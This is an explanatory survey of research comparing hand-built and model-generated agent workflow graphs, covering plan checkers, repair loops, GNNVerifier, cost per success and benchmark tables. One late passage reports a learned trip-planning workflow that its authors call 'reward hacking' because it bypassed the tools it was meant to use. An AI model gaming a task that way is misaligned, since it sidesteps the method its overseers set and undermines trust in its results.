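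Zhao and colleagues' loops have the same weakness. In one of their Daily Life cases, a conference attendee wants to post the conference poster online, print a copy for the boss, book a flight, pay the registration fee and find out what earlier attendees thought. The reference has a link from printing the poster to booking the flight, so a planner that booked the flight first would lose a point, even though neither step depends on the other.

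Some tests avoid this problem because they need no reference plan. *GRAFT* measures legality by checking links against the map alone. With plain planning, Llama-3.2-3B wrote links that weren't on the Hugging Face map 36% of the time.

Kang (2025), in *Scaling LLM Planning*, goes further and checks whether the plan works. Kang's NL2Flow system generated 2,296 planning problems, each with two to five actions and one or two goals. Actions and values have names such as a__1 and v__12, so the planner can't guess the order of the actions from their names. Action a__1 might need v__11, v__12 and v__13 and return v__15. Before running an action, the planner has to obtain every input, either by running another action that returns it or by asking the user, who can supply only some of the values.

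A symbolic planner, a conventional search program with exact rules, then checks the answer. A plan is sound if it can run, valid if it also reaches the goal, and optimal if no shorter plan does. Any valid plan passes, whatever route it takes.

Kang tested nine open models, including DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-405B, Llama-3.3-70B, Mixtral-8x22B and Qwen2.5-72B. (Two older coding models never produced plans in the right format.) On the problems that had a solution, Llama-3.1-405B did best:

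| What the plan had to do | Share of Llama-3.1-405B's plans |
|---|---|
| Run | 91% |
| Run and reach the goal | 85% |
| Reach the goal by a shortest route | 69% |

The last two rows show that about 16% of the plans reached the goal by a longer route than necessary and 15% failed. A test that accepted only the shortest plan would count both groups as failures. Scoring against a single reference can therefore greatly exaggerate the problem, but some plans still join steps wrongly when any valid route is accepted, even on problems with five actions or fewer.

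For most models, the length of the shortest plan best predicted whether they would find a valid plan. With the longer of two prompts, the share of actions that depended on one another's outputs also helped predict whether a plan would be optimal. All the models had trouble recognising unsolvable problems, much like the agents that carried on without a needed tool.

Prompt wording also changed the results. Across all the problems, Llama-3.3-70B wrote valid plans 77% of the time when the prompt described the actions in full sentences and 60% of the time when it listed the same facts briefly.

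Kang also asked the models to translate each problem into structured data without solving it. Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3 did this without omitting or inventing anything. Llama-3.1-405B's plans still failed on 15% of the solvable problems, so its difficulty was in working out the route. A symbolic planner can work out the route exactly from the translated problem, and Kang found that translating first gave better results than having the model plan directly. This method suits problems that spell out every input, output and goal, but the request about the boy and the girl with the book would need far more interpretation before a search program could use it.

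None of these experiments covers the strongest models of 2026. The nearest evidence is the benchmark by Sun and colleagues, whose judge could accept plans that differed from the reference. The judge found faulty logic in far fewer of GPT-5's complete plans than older models' link scores would suggest, but those plans broke instructions more often.

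## Whether checking can repair a generated graph

A system doesn't have to run a plan exactly as the planner first wrote it. An ordinary program can check the plan in a fraction of a second, and the planner can then fix what the program finds. Before anything runs, the program can confirm that:

- every operation in the plan exists in the pool
- every dependency refers to a step that is in the plan
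- no step waits for itself, directly or through other steps
- each operation returns a type of data that the next one accepts

These checks reject both of the faulty pose plans from earlier, but the plan that describes a stick figure aloud passes all four if a pose counts as an image. The program never reads the request, so it can't detect an operation that is wrong for the job or a missing step between two operations that fit together. A well-formed graph that divides the work badly therefore passes. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) calls such checks syntactic because they need no knowledge of the subject.

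### Finding a cycle

The cycle check uses the same method as finding an order of execution. The program counts how many steps each step is waiting for, then repeatedly crosses off steps with a count of zero and lowers the counts of the steps that were waiting for them. If steps remain but none has a count of zero, the plan contains a cycle.

Suppose the planner writes the correct pose plan but adds a link from Image-to-Text back to Pose-to-Image. The mistake is plausible because Pose-to-Image needs text and Image-to-Text produces a caption.

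| Step | Waits for | Count at the start | Count after crossing off Pose Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose Detection | nothing | 0 | crossed off |
| Pose-to-Image | Pose Detection, Image-to-Text | 2 | 1 |
| Image-to-Text | Pose-to-Image | 1 | 1 |
| Text-to-Speech | Image-to-Text | 1 | 1 |

Three steps remain and none has a count of 0, so the plan contains a cycle. To find it, the program starts at any remaining step and keeps moving to a remaining step that the current one waits for, until it reaches a step it has already visited. From Text-to-Speech it goes to Image-to-Text, then Pose-to-Image, then back to Image-to-Text. The last two steps form the cycle, and Text-to-Speech is only waiting behind them. The program can report the two steps to the planner, which should delete Pose-to-Image's dependency on Image-to-Text, since the text for the picture comes from the user.

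The type check would have missed this mistake, because every link in the plan is possible by itself.

### Sending the errors back

Finding an error helps only if the planner can fix it. *SPIN* (Ozaki and Patel, 2026) tested this with plans for monitoring and maintaining industrial equipment. The planner writes four numbered lists: the tasks, the agent for each task, its dependencies and its expected output. A program checks that the lists have the same length, the numbers run in order, every agent exists, and each task depends only on earlier ones, which rules out cycles. If a plan fails, the planner gets the list of errors and tries again.

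The table shows the share of 141 plans per model that passed:

| Model | Without the checker | With the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.5% | 100% |
| Granite 4 H Small | 94.3% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 97.9% | 97.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.1% | 17.0% |

The results depend heavily on the model. With the checker, 102 of GPT-OSS-120B's 141 plans still had lists of different lengths. A format with one entry per step, like HuggingGPT's, would make this bookkeeping error impossible.

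A more detailed error message can also help. *GenDAG* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had a model plan image generation from a catalogue of twelve operations, such as searching the web, writing a prompt and drawing the picture. Its checker applies 17 rules without calling a model and uses unusually fine types. A prompt for drawing a picture and a checklist for inspecting it are both text, but they have different types, so the checker rejects a plan that uses the checklist as the drawing prompt.

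For each error, the checker identifies the step and input concerned and suggests a repair. Bai and colleagues returned rejected plans to the planner, either with these details or with only a notice that they were rejected.

| Planner | Rejected plans | Fixed at the first try, bare rejection | Fixed at the first try, with details |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 42 | 29 | 39 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 48 | 41 | 46 |

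Both models fixed every plan within two tries when the rejection included details. They still fixed all but three of the 90 when it didn't, so the details mainly spared them a second attempt.

Few plans needed repair. The 48 rejected plans from MiMo-V2.6-Flash were 0.9% of its first plans. The model was given the catalogue and ten example plans. Its most common error was to give an operation a setting that the operation doesn't have.

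### An industrial-control study where every legal route is right

Feedback can work almost perfectly if the checker can test everything that makes an answer correct. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, tested language models on randomly generated state machines, which are maps of the conditions a plant can be in and the allowed changes between them. The model had to find a route from a faulty state to normal operation. A program checked every change in the proposed route against the map. If a change wasn't allowed, the program reported this to the model, which tried again, up to five times.

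The machines came in ten sizes, from 4 states to 25, with 20 machines of each size. These are the shares of valid routes:

| Model | First try, average of all sizes | After feedback, average of all sizes | After feedback, largest machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53% | 61% | 30% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 100% | 100% |

The small Llama model gained little because it often proposed a route it had already tried, although its instructions told it not to. (The paper's numbers don't fully agree. Its abstract counts 180 machines, while its tables cover 200.)

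Any permitted route to the goal counts as correct here, so a plan that passes the check can't be wrong, whereas in ordinary tool planning it still can be. A conventional search program would have found the shortest route every time, while GPT-4o's routes on the largest machines were on average about half a step longer than the shortest.

In a second test, models adjusted the power of two heaters to hold a temperature while a fan cooled one of them. This problem has no map of right answers, and the feedback loop did less well. In simulation, GPT-3.5's average error was 0.62 degrees, compared with 0.21 for a conventional controller.

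### When the checker rejects every plan

Checking can also do harm if nothing useful follows a rejection. *Dynamic AI Workflow Orchestration in Practice* (Elnashar, White and Schmidt, 2026) studied a system that turns software engineers' requests into workflows over 25 registered components, such as code analysis, testing and deployment tools. The study compared eight versions of the process, including workflows that experts designed by hand, on 50 requests with three runs each, or 1,200 runs in all.

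With simulated components, the full system produced workflows 80.63% similar in structure to the experts'. It chose the right components 88% of the time, its output reached 92% of the quality of the manual version, and it completed 99.3% of its runs.

In real deployment, it completed none. The models often wrote reasonable workflows but wrapped them in explanatory prose, and the program that read them accepted only strict JSON, a structured text format. After each rejection, the system switched to a placeholder workflow. Its recovery code could retry a broken component but could not repair a plan it couldn't read.

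The system's dashboards still showed moderate quality scores because the placeholders came with default values. Costs looked low because almost nothing had run. Elnashar and colleagues recommend counting real executions separately from quality scores, forcing the model's output into the required format, and adding a way to repair bad plans.

The 0% comes from one system with one badly matched parser, as they acknowledge, so it is weak evidence about generated graphs in general. The version that filled in prepared templates also scored 0%, because it depended on the same checking and component-calling code. The study does show that plans can score well against reference workflows even when none of them run.

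### GNNVerifier: learning to spot a plausible mistake

The hardest faults to find are in plans that pass every simple check. Hao and colleagues trained a small graph neural network, GNNVerifier, to look for them. The planner from Wu and colleagues uses the same kind of network to choose a plan's operations, while GNNVerifier judges the finished plan.

The plan becomes a graph in which each node holds an operation and the wording of its step. An extra start node leads to every step that depends on nothing. The network knows how well the wording fits the chosen operation compared with the ten most similar ones. For each link from A to B, it also gets the grade of type fit from the first section:

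compatibility = |out(A) ∩ in(B)| / max(|in(B)|, 1)

The "max" only prevents division by zero when B has no input types.

Compatibility can't reveal a missing step, so the network also uses how often B comes directly after A in example plans, and how often B comes after A with one or two operations in between. If the examples often go from Pose Detection to Pose-to-Image to Image-to-Text, a direct link from Pose Detection to Image-to-Text may be missing a step, even if the types match.

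The network passes information along the links three times, so its assessment of each step also reflects the steps around it. It then produces a score for the whole plan and a risk for each step and link.

To learn this, the network needs examples of bad plans with the errors marked, which the benchmarks don't have. Hao and colleagues made them by damaging correct plans in three ways:

- They replaced an operation with another one, usually a similar one.
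- They deleted one or more steps in a row and joined the steps on either side.
- They replaced two to four steps in a row with a single operation.

Each correct plan had two to four damaged copies, most with only one kind of damage. The new links had to pass the type check, so the network couldn't succeed by looking for type errors. For example, deleting Pose-to-Image from the pose plan would produce the stick-figure plan.

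If a new plan scores too low, the system sends it back to the language model that wrote it, along with the riskiest steps and links and up to three candidate operations for each. The model can make at most three edits, each of which replaces an operation or inserts one into a link. The network then scores the plan again, and the system keeps the new version only if its score has risen. For the stick-figure plan, inserting Pose-to-Image into the suspicious link would be enough.

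### What GNNVerifier improved

Hao and colleagues tested GNNVerifier on 500 requests from each of four pools and compared it with three other ways of correcting a plan. In self-revision, the model reviewed its own plan without a diagnosis. In the second method, a language model acted as the reviewer. In the map check, a program looked for links that weren't on the operation graph and prompted the planner to fix them. Each method could revise the plan once.

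These are the exact-match results for complete plans by GPT-4o:

| Pool | No correction | Self-revision | Language-model reviewer | Map check | GNNVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 34.2% | 31.2% | 34.0% | 34.8% | 43.8% |
| Multimedia | 49.6% | 48.4% | 50.7% | 51.6% | 58.6% |
| Daily Life | 72.8% | 48.2% | 46.8% | 72.8% | 78.8% |
| UltraTool | 36.8% | 30.8% | 26.5% | 42.4% | 42.8% |

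Self-revision made the plans worse on all four pools. On Daily Life, GPT-4o chose services almost as accurately as before (node F1 went from 0.971 to 0.969) but connected them much less accurately (link F1 fell from 0.842 to 0.601). A model that has no specific error to fix can easily change things that were right.

The map check had no effect on Daily Life, where every service can follow every other, and very little on Hugging Face. On UltraTool it came within half a point of GNNVerifier and had slightly higher node F1 and link F1. It probably did well there because the map comes from the dataset's own plans.

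GNNVerifier's gains also depended on the planner. When GPT-4o planned step by step, GNNVerifier raised its exact-match accuracy on Daily Life from 45.2% to 76.4%. When Wu and colleagues' network chose the operations, accuracy on Hugging Face was already 41.2%, and GNNVerifier raised it only to 43.8%. The better planner had therefore already achieved most of the gain on that pool. Results with Qwen3-235B were similar, and accuracy on complete Hugging Face plans rose from 34.2% to 45.8%.

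Passing information between steps mattered. When Hao and colleagues replaced the network with one that didn't do this, only 33.0% of the complete Hugging Face plans matched, fewer than with no correction.

Even after GNNVerifier's corrections, 56% of the Hugging Face plans didn't match the reference, though some of these were probably acceptable anyway. The gains may also be slightly misleading, because GNNVerifier was trained on plans from the same datasets and may partly have learned which of several acceptable plans a dataset tends to use as the reference. Like GRAFT, it needs example plans to train on.

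### Five kinds of error

Hao and colleagues also sorted the errors in GPT-4o's plans before and after GNNVerifier's corrections. They compared three planners: GPT-4o writing a complete plan, GPT-4o planning step by step, and Wu and colleagues' network.

| Error | What it means | Change after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | A step uses the wrong operation | One of the two clearest falls for complete plans; no change on Daily Life for the other two planners |
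| Missing tool | The plan leaves out a necessary step | The other clearest fall for complete plans; also fell for the other planners |
| Dependency error | A link joins operations whose types don't match | Fell for complete plans; rose from 2 to 3 on Daily Life for the step-by-step planner; 0 before and after for the network |
| Edge fail | A link is possible but doesn't suit the request | Fell for all three planners |
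| Other | For example, an empty plan or an unnecessary operation | No separate trend reported |

The network planner made no dependency errors even before correction, so a type check can't find any of its errors. GNNVerifier reduced some of them, but its permitted edits can't delete an unnecessary step or reorder existing steps.

### What a trial run adds

A system can also test a plan by running it. Fan and Ma (2026), in *CHATDIFY*, had models build workflows for Dify, a platform where users normally connect ready-made blocks by hand. A program first checks each workflow's structure, settings and references. The system then runs the workflow on invented inputs in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the platform, and a language model judges whether the output does what the user asked. The system sends any problems back to a model for repair.

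Fan and Ma switched these checks on and off for 100 tasks. The table shows the share of tasks that succeeded:

| Model | No checks | Program checks only | Trial runs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.7 Max | 71% | 73% | 93% | 96% |
| GLM-5.1 | 60% | 71% | 83% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 33% | 44% | 67% | 75% |

Trial runs helped far more than program checks did, but these results probably overstate the benefit. The system fixed problems reported by the same judge that decided whether a workflow succeeded, and that judge was the same model that wrote the workflow. If the model misunderstood the request when writing the workflow, it could repeat the mistake when judging it. A trial run also needs a place where mistakes are harmless, which is easy to arrange for a summary but harder for a hotel payment.

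### Which faults remain

Simple checks can remove nearly all invented steps, cycles, mismatched types and references to missing steps, if the planner can act on the errors. GNNVerifier and trial runs can also fix some wrong operations and missing steps, but many remain.

Checking the plan's form doesn't make the agent more careful about its work, either. Ozaki and Patel compared 95 tasks with and without SPIN, which checks the plan's form and also stops a run early once a model judges that there is enough information to answer. With SPIN, the agent repeated steps in 10.5% of tasks, compared with 35.8% without it, probably because of the early stopping. But it skipped or botched the verification of important claims in 47.4% of tasks, compared with 50.5% without SPIN, and failed to ask for a needed clarification in 26.3%, compared with 24.2%.

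A sound plan can also produce a bad result. Every plan that Bai and colleagues ran had passed all 17 rules, but only 17.75% of the resulting images passed a later check for everything they should contain. The image generator caused many of these failures, such as the missing book in the picture of the girl, and no check of the plan could have prevented those.

If an agent changes its plan during the run, the earlier checks no longer cover it. *Agentproof* (2026), which describes a checker for agent workflows, warns that its guarantees no longer hold unless the checker examines the changed graph again. An agent that replans after every unexpected result has to repeat the checks each time, which takes little time and computing if an ordinary program does them and much more if they require a trial run.

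## Fixed and generated graphs compared on the same tasks

Checking can improve a generated graph, but a team that expects many similar requests could write one graph by hand and do without the planner. In 2026, several groups compared the two approaches on the same tasks with the same model. Which worked better depended largely on how strong the model was and how much work people had put into each approach.

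### Nineteen tasks with one model

Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, built agents for 19 tasks in finance, medicine, scheduling and other areas, all running on DeepSeek-V3.1. They tried these methods on each task:

- a fixed workflow, which one of them had written for that task
- a ReAct loop with the same tools
- a complete program that the model wrote for each request, using the same tools, and then ran (a generated graph)
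- a single prompt without tools

The scores are mostly shares of correct answers.

| Task | Fixed workflow | ReAct | Generated program | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out a date | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Name a geometric shape | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Answer questions about a small table of penguins | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| Judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
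| Answer questions about financial reports | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| Work in a medical records system | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| Compute a medical score from a formula | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Compute a medical score from written rules | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Solve a murder mystery | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Track where objects are | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Assign people to teams | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
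| Schedule appointments | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Plan meetings | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Plan a trip through several cities | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Work out airline fees | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Work out US income tax | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Apply basketball league rules | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Solve word problems that use a table | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
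| Serve customers of a shop (τ-bench) | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Cost per 100 tasks | $0.70 | $1.66 | $0.90 | $0.44 |

The fixed workflows scored best on nine tasks and tied for best on a tenth task. On average, they beat ReAct by eight points and cost less than half as much.

ReAct beat the fixed workflow on seven tasks, though some of the gaps are tiny. In the shop task, the four-point gap is about two of the 54 conversations. The fixed workflow did worse on the penguin questions, where the model got 93% right from a single prompt but only 63% when the workflow split the job into steps. Splitting a job that a model can already do in one go adds places to make mistakes.

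The generated programs did very badly on the shop task, probably because the customer explains the problem over several messages and the model had to write the whole program too early. They did best of all on the object-tracking task, where the request contains everything the program needs.

People also put far more work into the fixed workflows. Over about six weeks, each member of the group took one to three tasks and tried out different tools, prompts and agent loops on practice data. The group gave ReAct the resulting tools but only a default prompt, which left out the order of steps that each workflow's designer had worked out. Kumar and colleagues say that tuning a ReAct agent by hand is slow and expensive, and that a few badly planned ReAct experiments cost hundreds of dollars.

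### Nanophotonic design with five models

A study of one model can't show whether the advantage lasts as models improve. *HALO* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on nanophotonic design, the design of tiny structures that control light. Of its 52 tasks, 20 come from the researchers' own laboratory, 21 come from published papers and 11 are open-ended. The system proposes a design, simulates it, scores the result and tries again, for up to five rounds or one hour.

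They gave the model three degrees of freedom:

- In the fixed workflow, the model fills in a structured description of the design once per round. A program checks the description and runs the simulation.
- The structured agent chooses its own steps and can read and write files, but has to simulate its designs through the same structured description.
- The coding agent also chooses its own steps, and writes its own simulation code.

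| Model | Fixed workflow | Structured agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1% | 11.6% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.5% | 37.0% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.4% | 65.6% | 68.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.0% | 49.8% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.1% | 68.9% | 79.8% |

The fixed workflow clearly beat both agents with the two Gemini 2.5 models. The coding agent scored 32.3% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 68.8% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Flash is a smaller kind of model, but the coding agent also gained 35 points between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the fixed workflow gained only five.

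These percentages give each of the three groups of tasks equal weight, so they don't show how many more tasks one method completed than the other. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the coding agent completed 43 of the 52 tasks and the fixed workflow completed 38. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 36 and 34. Each method ran once per task, so a gap of two tasks could easily be luck. Sonnet's coding agent got its lead from the published and open-ended designs, taken together, while the fixed workflow completed one more of the laboratory tasks.

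Across all five models, broken code or misplaced files caused 50 of the coding agent's 115 failures and none of the fixed workflow's. Models that program better make fewer of these mistakes, which may be why the coding agent improved so much with stronger models.

### What a success costs

A cheap method that often fails can cost more in the end than an expensive one that works. A simple way to account for this is

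cost per success = cost per attempt / share of attempts that succeed

In the table of 19 tasks, 100 correct answers cost $1.09 with the fixed workflows, $1.84 with generated programs and $2.96 with ReAct. The single prompt was cheapest at $0.94, but it got nothing right in the medical records system.

Zhang and colleagues report the inverse, successes per million tokens:

| Model | Fixed workflow | Structured agent | Coding agent |
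|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.835 | 0.075 | 0.231 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.640 | 0.172 | 0.092 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.785 | 0.278 | 0.405 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.571 | 0.272 | 0.249 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.327 | 0.474 | 0.604 |

The fixed workflow used the fewest tokens per completed task with every model, including the two with which the coding agent completed more tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the fixed workflow used about 430,000 tokens per completed task, compared with 1.7 million for the coding agent.

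The extra successes took even more tokens each. Over the 52 tasks, the coding agent used about 71 million tokens and the fixed workflow about 16 million. The agent produced five more working designs, at roughly 11 million additional tokens each. That may be worthwhile for a laboratory that needs the design but wasteful for a company that handles thousands of routine requests.

Token counts probably exaggerate the cost difference, because much of what an agent in a loop reads is cached history, which costs less than new text. The gap can still be large. A purpose-built pipeline in *Beyond Generalist LLMs* (2026) used about 55,000 tokens to write a working agent, while the general coding agents Cline and Roo used about 1 million and 1.5 million.

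### The same graph, enforced or written in the prompt

A designer who knows the right steps can put them in the prompt instead of enforcing them with a program. *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) compared these two approaches using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and graphs for three kinds of customer service. In the program version, LangGraph, a common toolkit for agent workflows, showed the model the instructions for one step at a time and made an extra model call at each branch to choose the path. In the prompt version, the model saw the whole graph and kept track of its own position. Each version handled 200 simulated conversations for each kind of customer service.

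| Job | Steps in the graph | Failed, enforced | Failed, in the prompt | Cost per success, enforced | Cost per success, in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking travel | 14 | 24.0% | 11.5% | $0.101 | $0.116 |
| Solving problems with Zoom | 14 | 9.0% | 0.5% | $0.059 | $0.076 |
| Handling insurance claims | 55 | 17.0% | 5.0% | $0.210 | $0.235 |

The enforced graph cost slightly less per success because its prompts were shorter, but most companies would pay about two cents more to avoid failing a customer.

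Many of the enforced version's failures began with a wrong step. For example, if it misjudged the type of an insurance claim at the start, it went on to ask the wrong questions and apply the wrong rules. In one travel conversation, it asked the same question three times before offering any options. The model that could see the whole graph mostly avoided these problems.

Claude played both the agent and the customer and judged the conversations, which could bias the result. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored the same conversations, the prompt version was significantly better on 11 of 15 comparisons and significantly worse on none. However, a model given the graph in a prompt can skip a check that a program would always run.

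The experiment on 19 tasks had a similar result. Kumar and colleagues' hand-tuned single prompts averaged 0.56, the same as ReAct, and much of the prompts' gain came from instructions that described a procedure.

### Whether stronger models still need the help

*OOPMAS* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared graphs generated for each request with a fixed graph from AFlow, the automatic search described earlier. The test used 120 problems, split equally among programming, mathematics and answering questions from text. With the small model GPT-5-nano, the fixed graph scored 65.4% and the generated graphs 51.0%, because the workflow code the model wrote was too unreliable. With GPT-5.2, the generated graphs scored 92.4% and beat the fixed graph by about 27 points.

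This is weaker evidence that generated graphs overtake fixed ones than it appears, because AFlow had to use one workflow for all three kinds of problem. In the main test, with GPT-5, its search settled on a programming workflow that scored 90% on programming and 0% on the other two kinds. A designer would normally give each kind its own workflow and add a router, as FlowBank does.

The generated graphs also benefited from known solutions, which a real system wouldn't have. For up to five rounds, the system scored each answer against the solution, and if the answer was wrong, the model diagnosed the problem and rewrote the workflow. Most requests ended after a single agent call, so many of the generated graphs had only one node.

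*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) reports a better-matched test with newer models. The tasks came mainly from MLE-bench, a set of past machine-learning competitions. The paper compares four published systems that guide the model with extra machinery, such as a search tree of candidate solutions, with a single coding session in which the model could run programs and choose what to try. Every system used the same model and hardware and had 24 hours.

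With GLM 5.2, the plain session won a medal in 62.5% of the competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best published system. No published system was significantly better with any of the strong models. A published system scored higher only with the much smaller Gemma 4 31B, and the margins of error overlapped. Brilliantov and colleagues argue that training a model to work as a coding agent now supplies what designers used to build around it. Model calls cost about $12 per run for the plain session and $2 for one published system, but both also needed a graphics processor, which cost at least $24 to rent for a day.

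Two smaller results differ on whether supplied procedures still matter for capable models. *MAPLE* (2026) gives a phone-operating agent a playbook of explicit rules. The playbook helped smaller models, but Claude Opus 4.8 completed 63.35% of the tasks with or without it. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), however, found that procedures supplied by developers still mattered with GPT-5.6 Sol.

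Better models can also improve fixed graphs by writing them. Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write and revise workflows for eight of their tasks, then ran the workflows with DeepSeek-V3. The hand-written workflows averaged 0.55 on these tasks, and the best set of learned ones averaged 0.76. On the trip-planning task, the score rose from 0.21 to 1.00 with a workflow that solved the puzzles using ordinary search code and no language model. Kumar and colleagues call this "reward hacking" because the workflow bypassed the tools it was supposed to use, but most such programs also worked on new examples of the same task.

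### StructureClaw: what the model was missing

Strong models can still lack specialist knowledge. *StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on structural engineering tasks, such as analysing the forces in a steel frame. An agent passed a task only if it chose the right kind of analysis, built a correct model of the structure, got the right numbers from the analysis software and reported them.

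In the restricted version, the agent had one general skill for describing structures and the skill for the requested analysis. In the full version, it could also route the request to a specialised skill with guidance for that type of structure and rules for validating the result. End-to-end success rose from 22.0% to 82.9%. The restricted agents produced a structural model in 87.0% of attempts, but it matched the reference in only 25.0% of attempts.

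All nine models gained at least 40 points. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best restricted score, 40.0%, and rose to 86.7%. Even strong models gain here, presumably because a model can't work out a profession's conventions by reasoning.

Qin and colleagues warn that the two versions differ in routing, guidance, expected outputs and validation, so the 60.9-point gain can't be attributed to any one of them. They also designed both the skills and the test, and the skills may fit the test's reference answers unusually well.

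Both versions let the agent choose its next action in a loop instead of following a fixed graph. When Qin and colleagues replaced their own loop with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, and kept the same tools and skills, the success rate with GLM-5.2 hardly changed (from 97.3% to 96.7%), but OpenClaw took nearly twice as long. So the specialist knowledge raised the success rate, and the custom loop mainly saved time.

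### Tuning, budgets and what counts as generated

Many of these comparisons set a tuned method against an untuned one. Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, ran six published multi-agent workflows without adapting them to each task. On ten sets of problems, with GPT-4.1, five of the six scored 1.7 to 8.8 points below a single agent. But on GAIA, a test of web research and file reading, one of those five, Jarvis, which uses HuggingGPT's four stages, solved 77 of the 165 tasks, compared with 62 for the single agent, and used 28% fewer tokens. An untuned workflow can therefore suit one kind of work and do badly on others. Kumar and colleagues, by contrast, had spent weeks fitting theirs.

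A fair comparison also requires tuning the agent. On the eight tasks in Kumar and colleagues' learning experiments, ReAct averaged 0.44 with tools designed by people and 0.54 with tools that a program had extracted from earlier runs. The higher score was almost as good as that of the hand-written workflows, so part of the original gap may have come from giving ReAct tools that suited the fixed workflow better. However, ReAct with the extracted tools cost $11.17 per 100 tasks, compared with $0.49 for the workflows.

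The software an agent runs in can determine whether a workflow helps or hurts. *ReFigBench* (2026) had agents rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, with and without a specialised workflow. The workflow raised GPT-5.5's score by 3.2 points in OpenAI's Codex and lowered it by 2.2 points in Claude Code.

Equal budgets are hard to define when the methods work so differently. In the optical tests, every method had five rounds and one hour, but in each round the fixed workflow made one planning call, while an agent could take dozens of actions. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the coding agent's planning used about 1.2 million tokens per task, over 50 times as many as the fixed workflow's 22,000. Nobody tested how well the fixed workflow would do with 50 times as many tokens, for example by trying many designs and keeping the best.

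Most of the agents that did well in these tests also never wrote a whole task graph. The coding agents in the optical tests and the machine-learning competitions acted step by step, so their success is little evidence about graphs that a model generates before work starts. Results were less encouraging in the tests that did include such graphs. Kumar and colleagues' generated programs scored seven points below ReAct. In *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026), workflows written by a language model scored 40.5% and 33.0% on two sets of questions about long documents, while a single agent scored 48.0% and 38.0%. That test used a small, eight-billion-parameter model.

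*Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of a dynamic workflow with recent models. It used Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 to translate a particle-collision simulation from Fortran to C++. With very little supervision, Claude wrote a workflow script in which many subagents translated files at the same time and one subagent combined the results. The alternative was a simple loop that the researchers had designed, in which one agent wrote code and another reviewed it. A program capped the number of steps and rejected forbidden actions.

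Over fourteen experiments, the simple loop translated about as many files as the parallel workflow at about a third of the cost per file. People had written the specification and the plan for both, so neither model had to work out the task alone. The loop ran in the researchers' own software, and some of the saving may come from the close control this gave them over how the provider stored and reused text.
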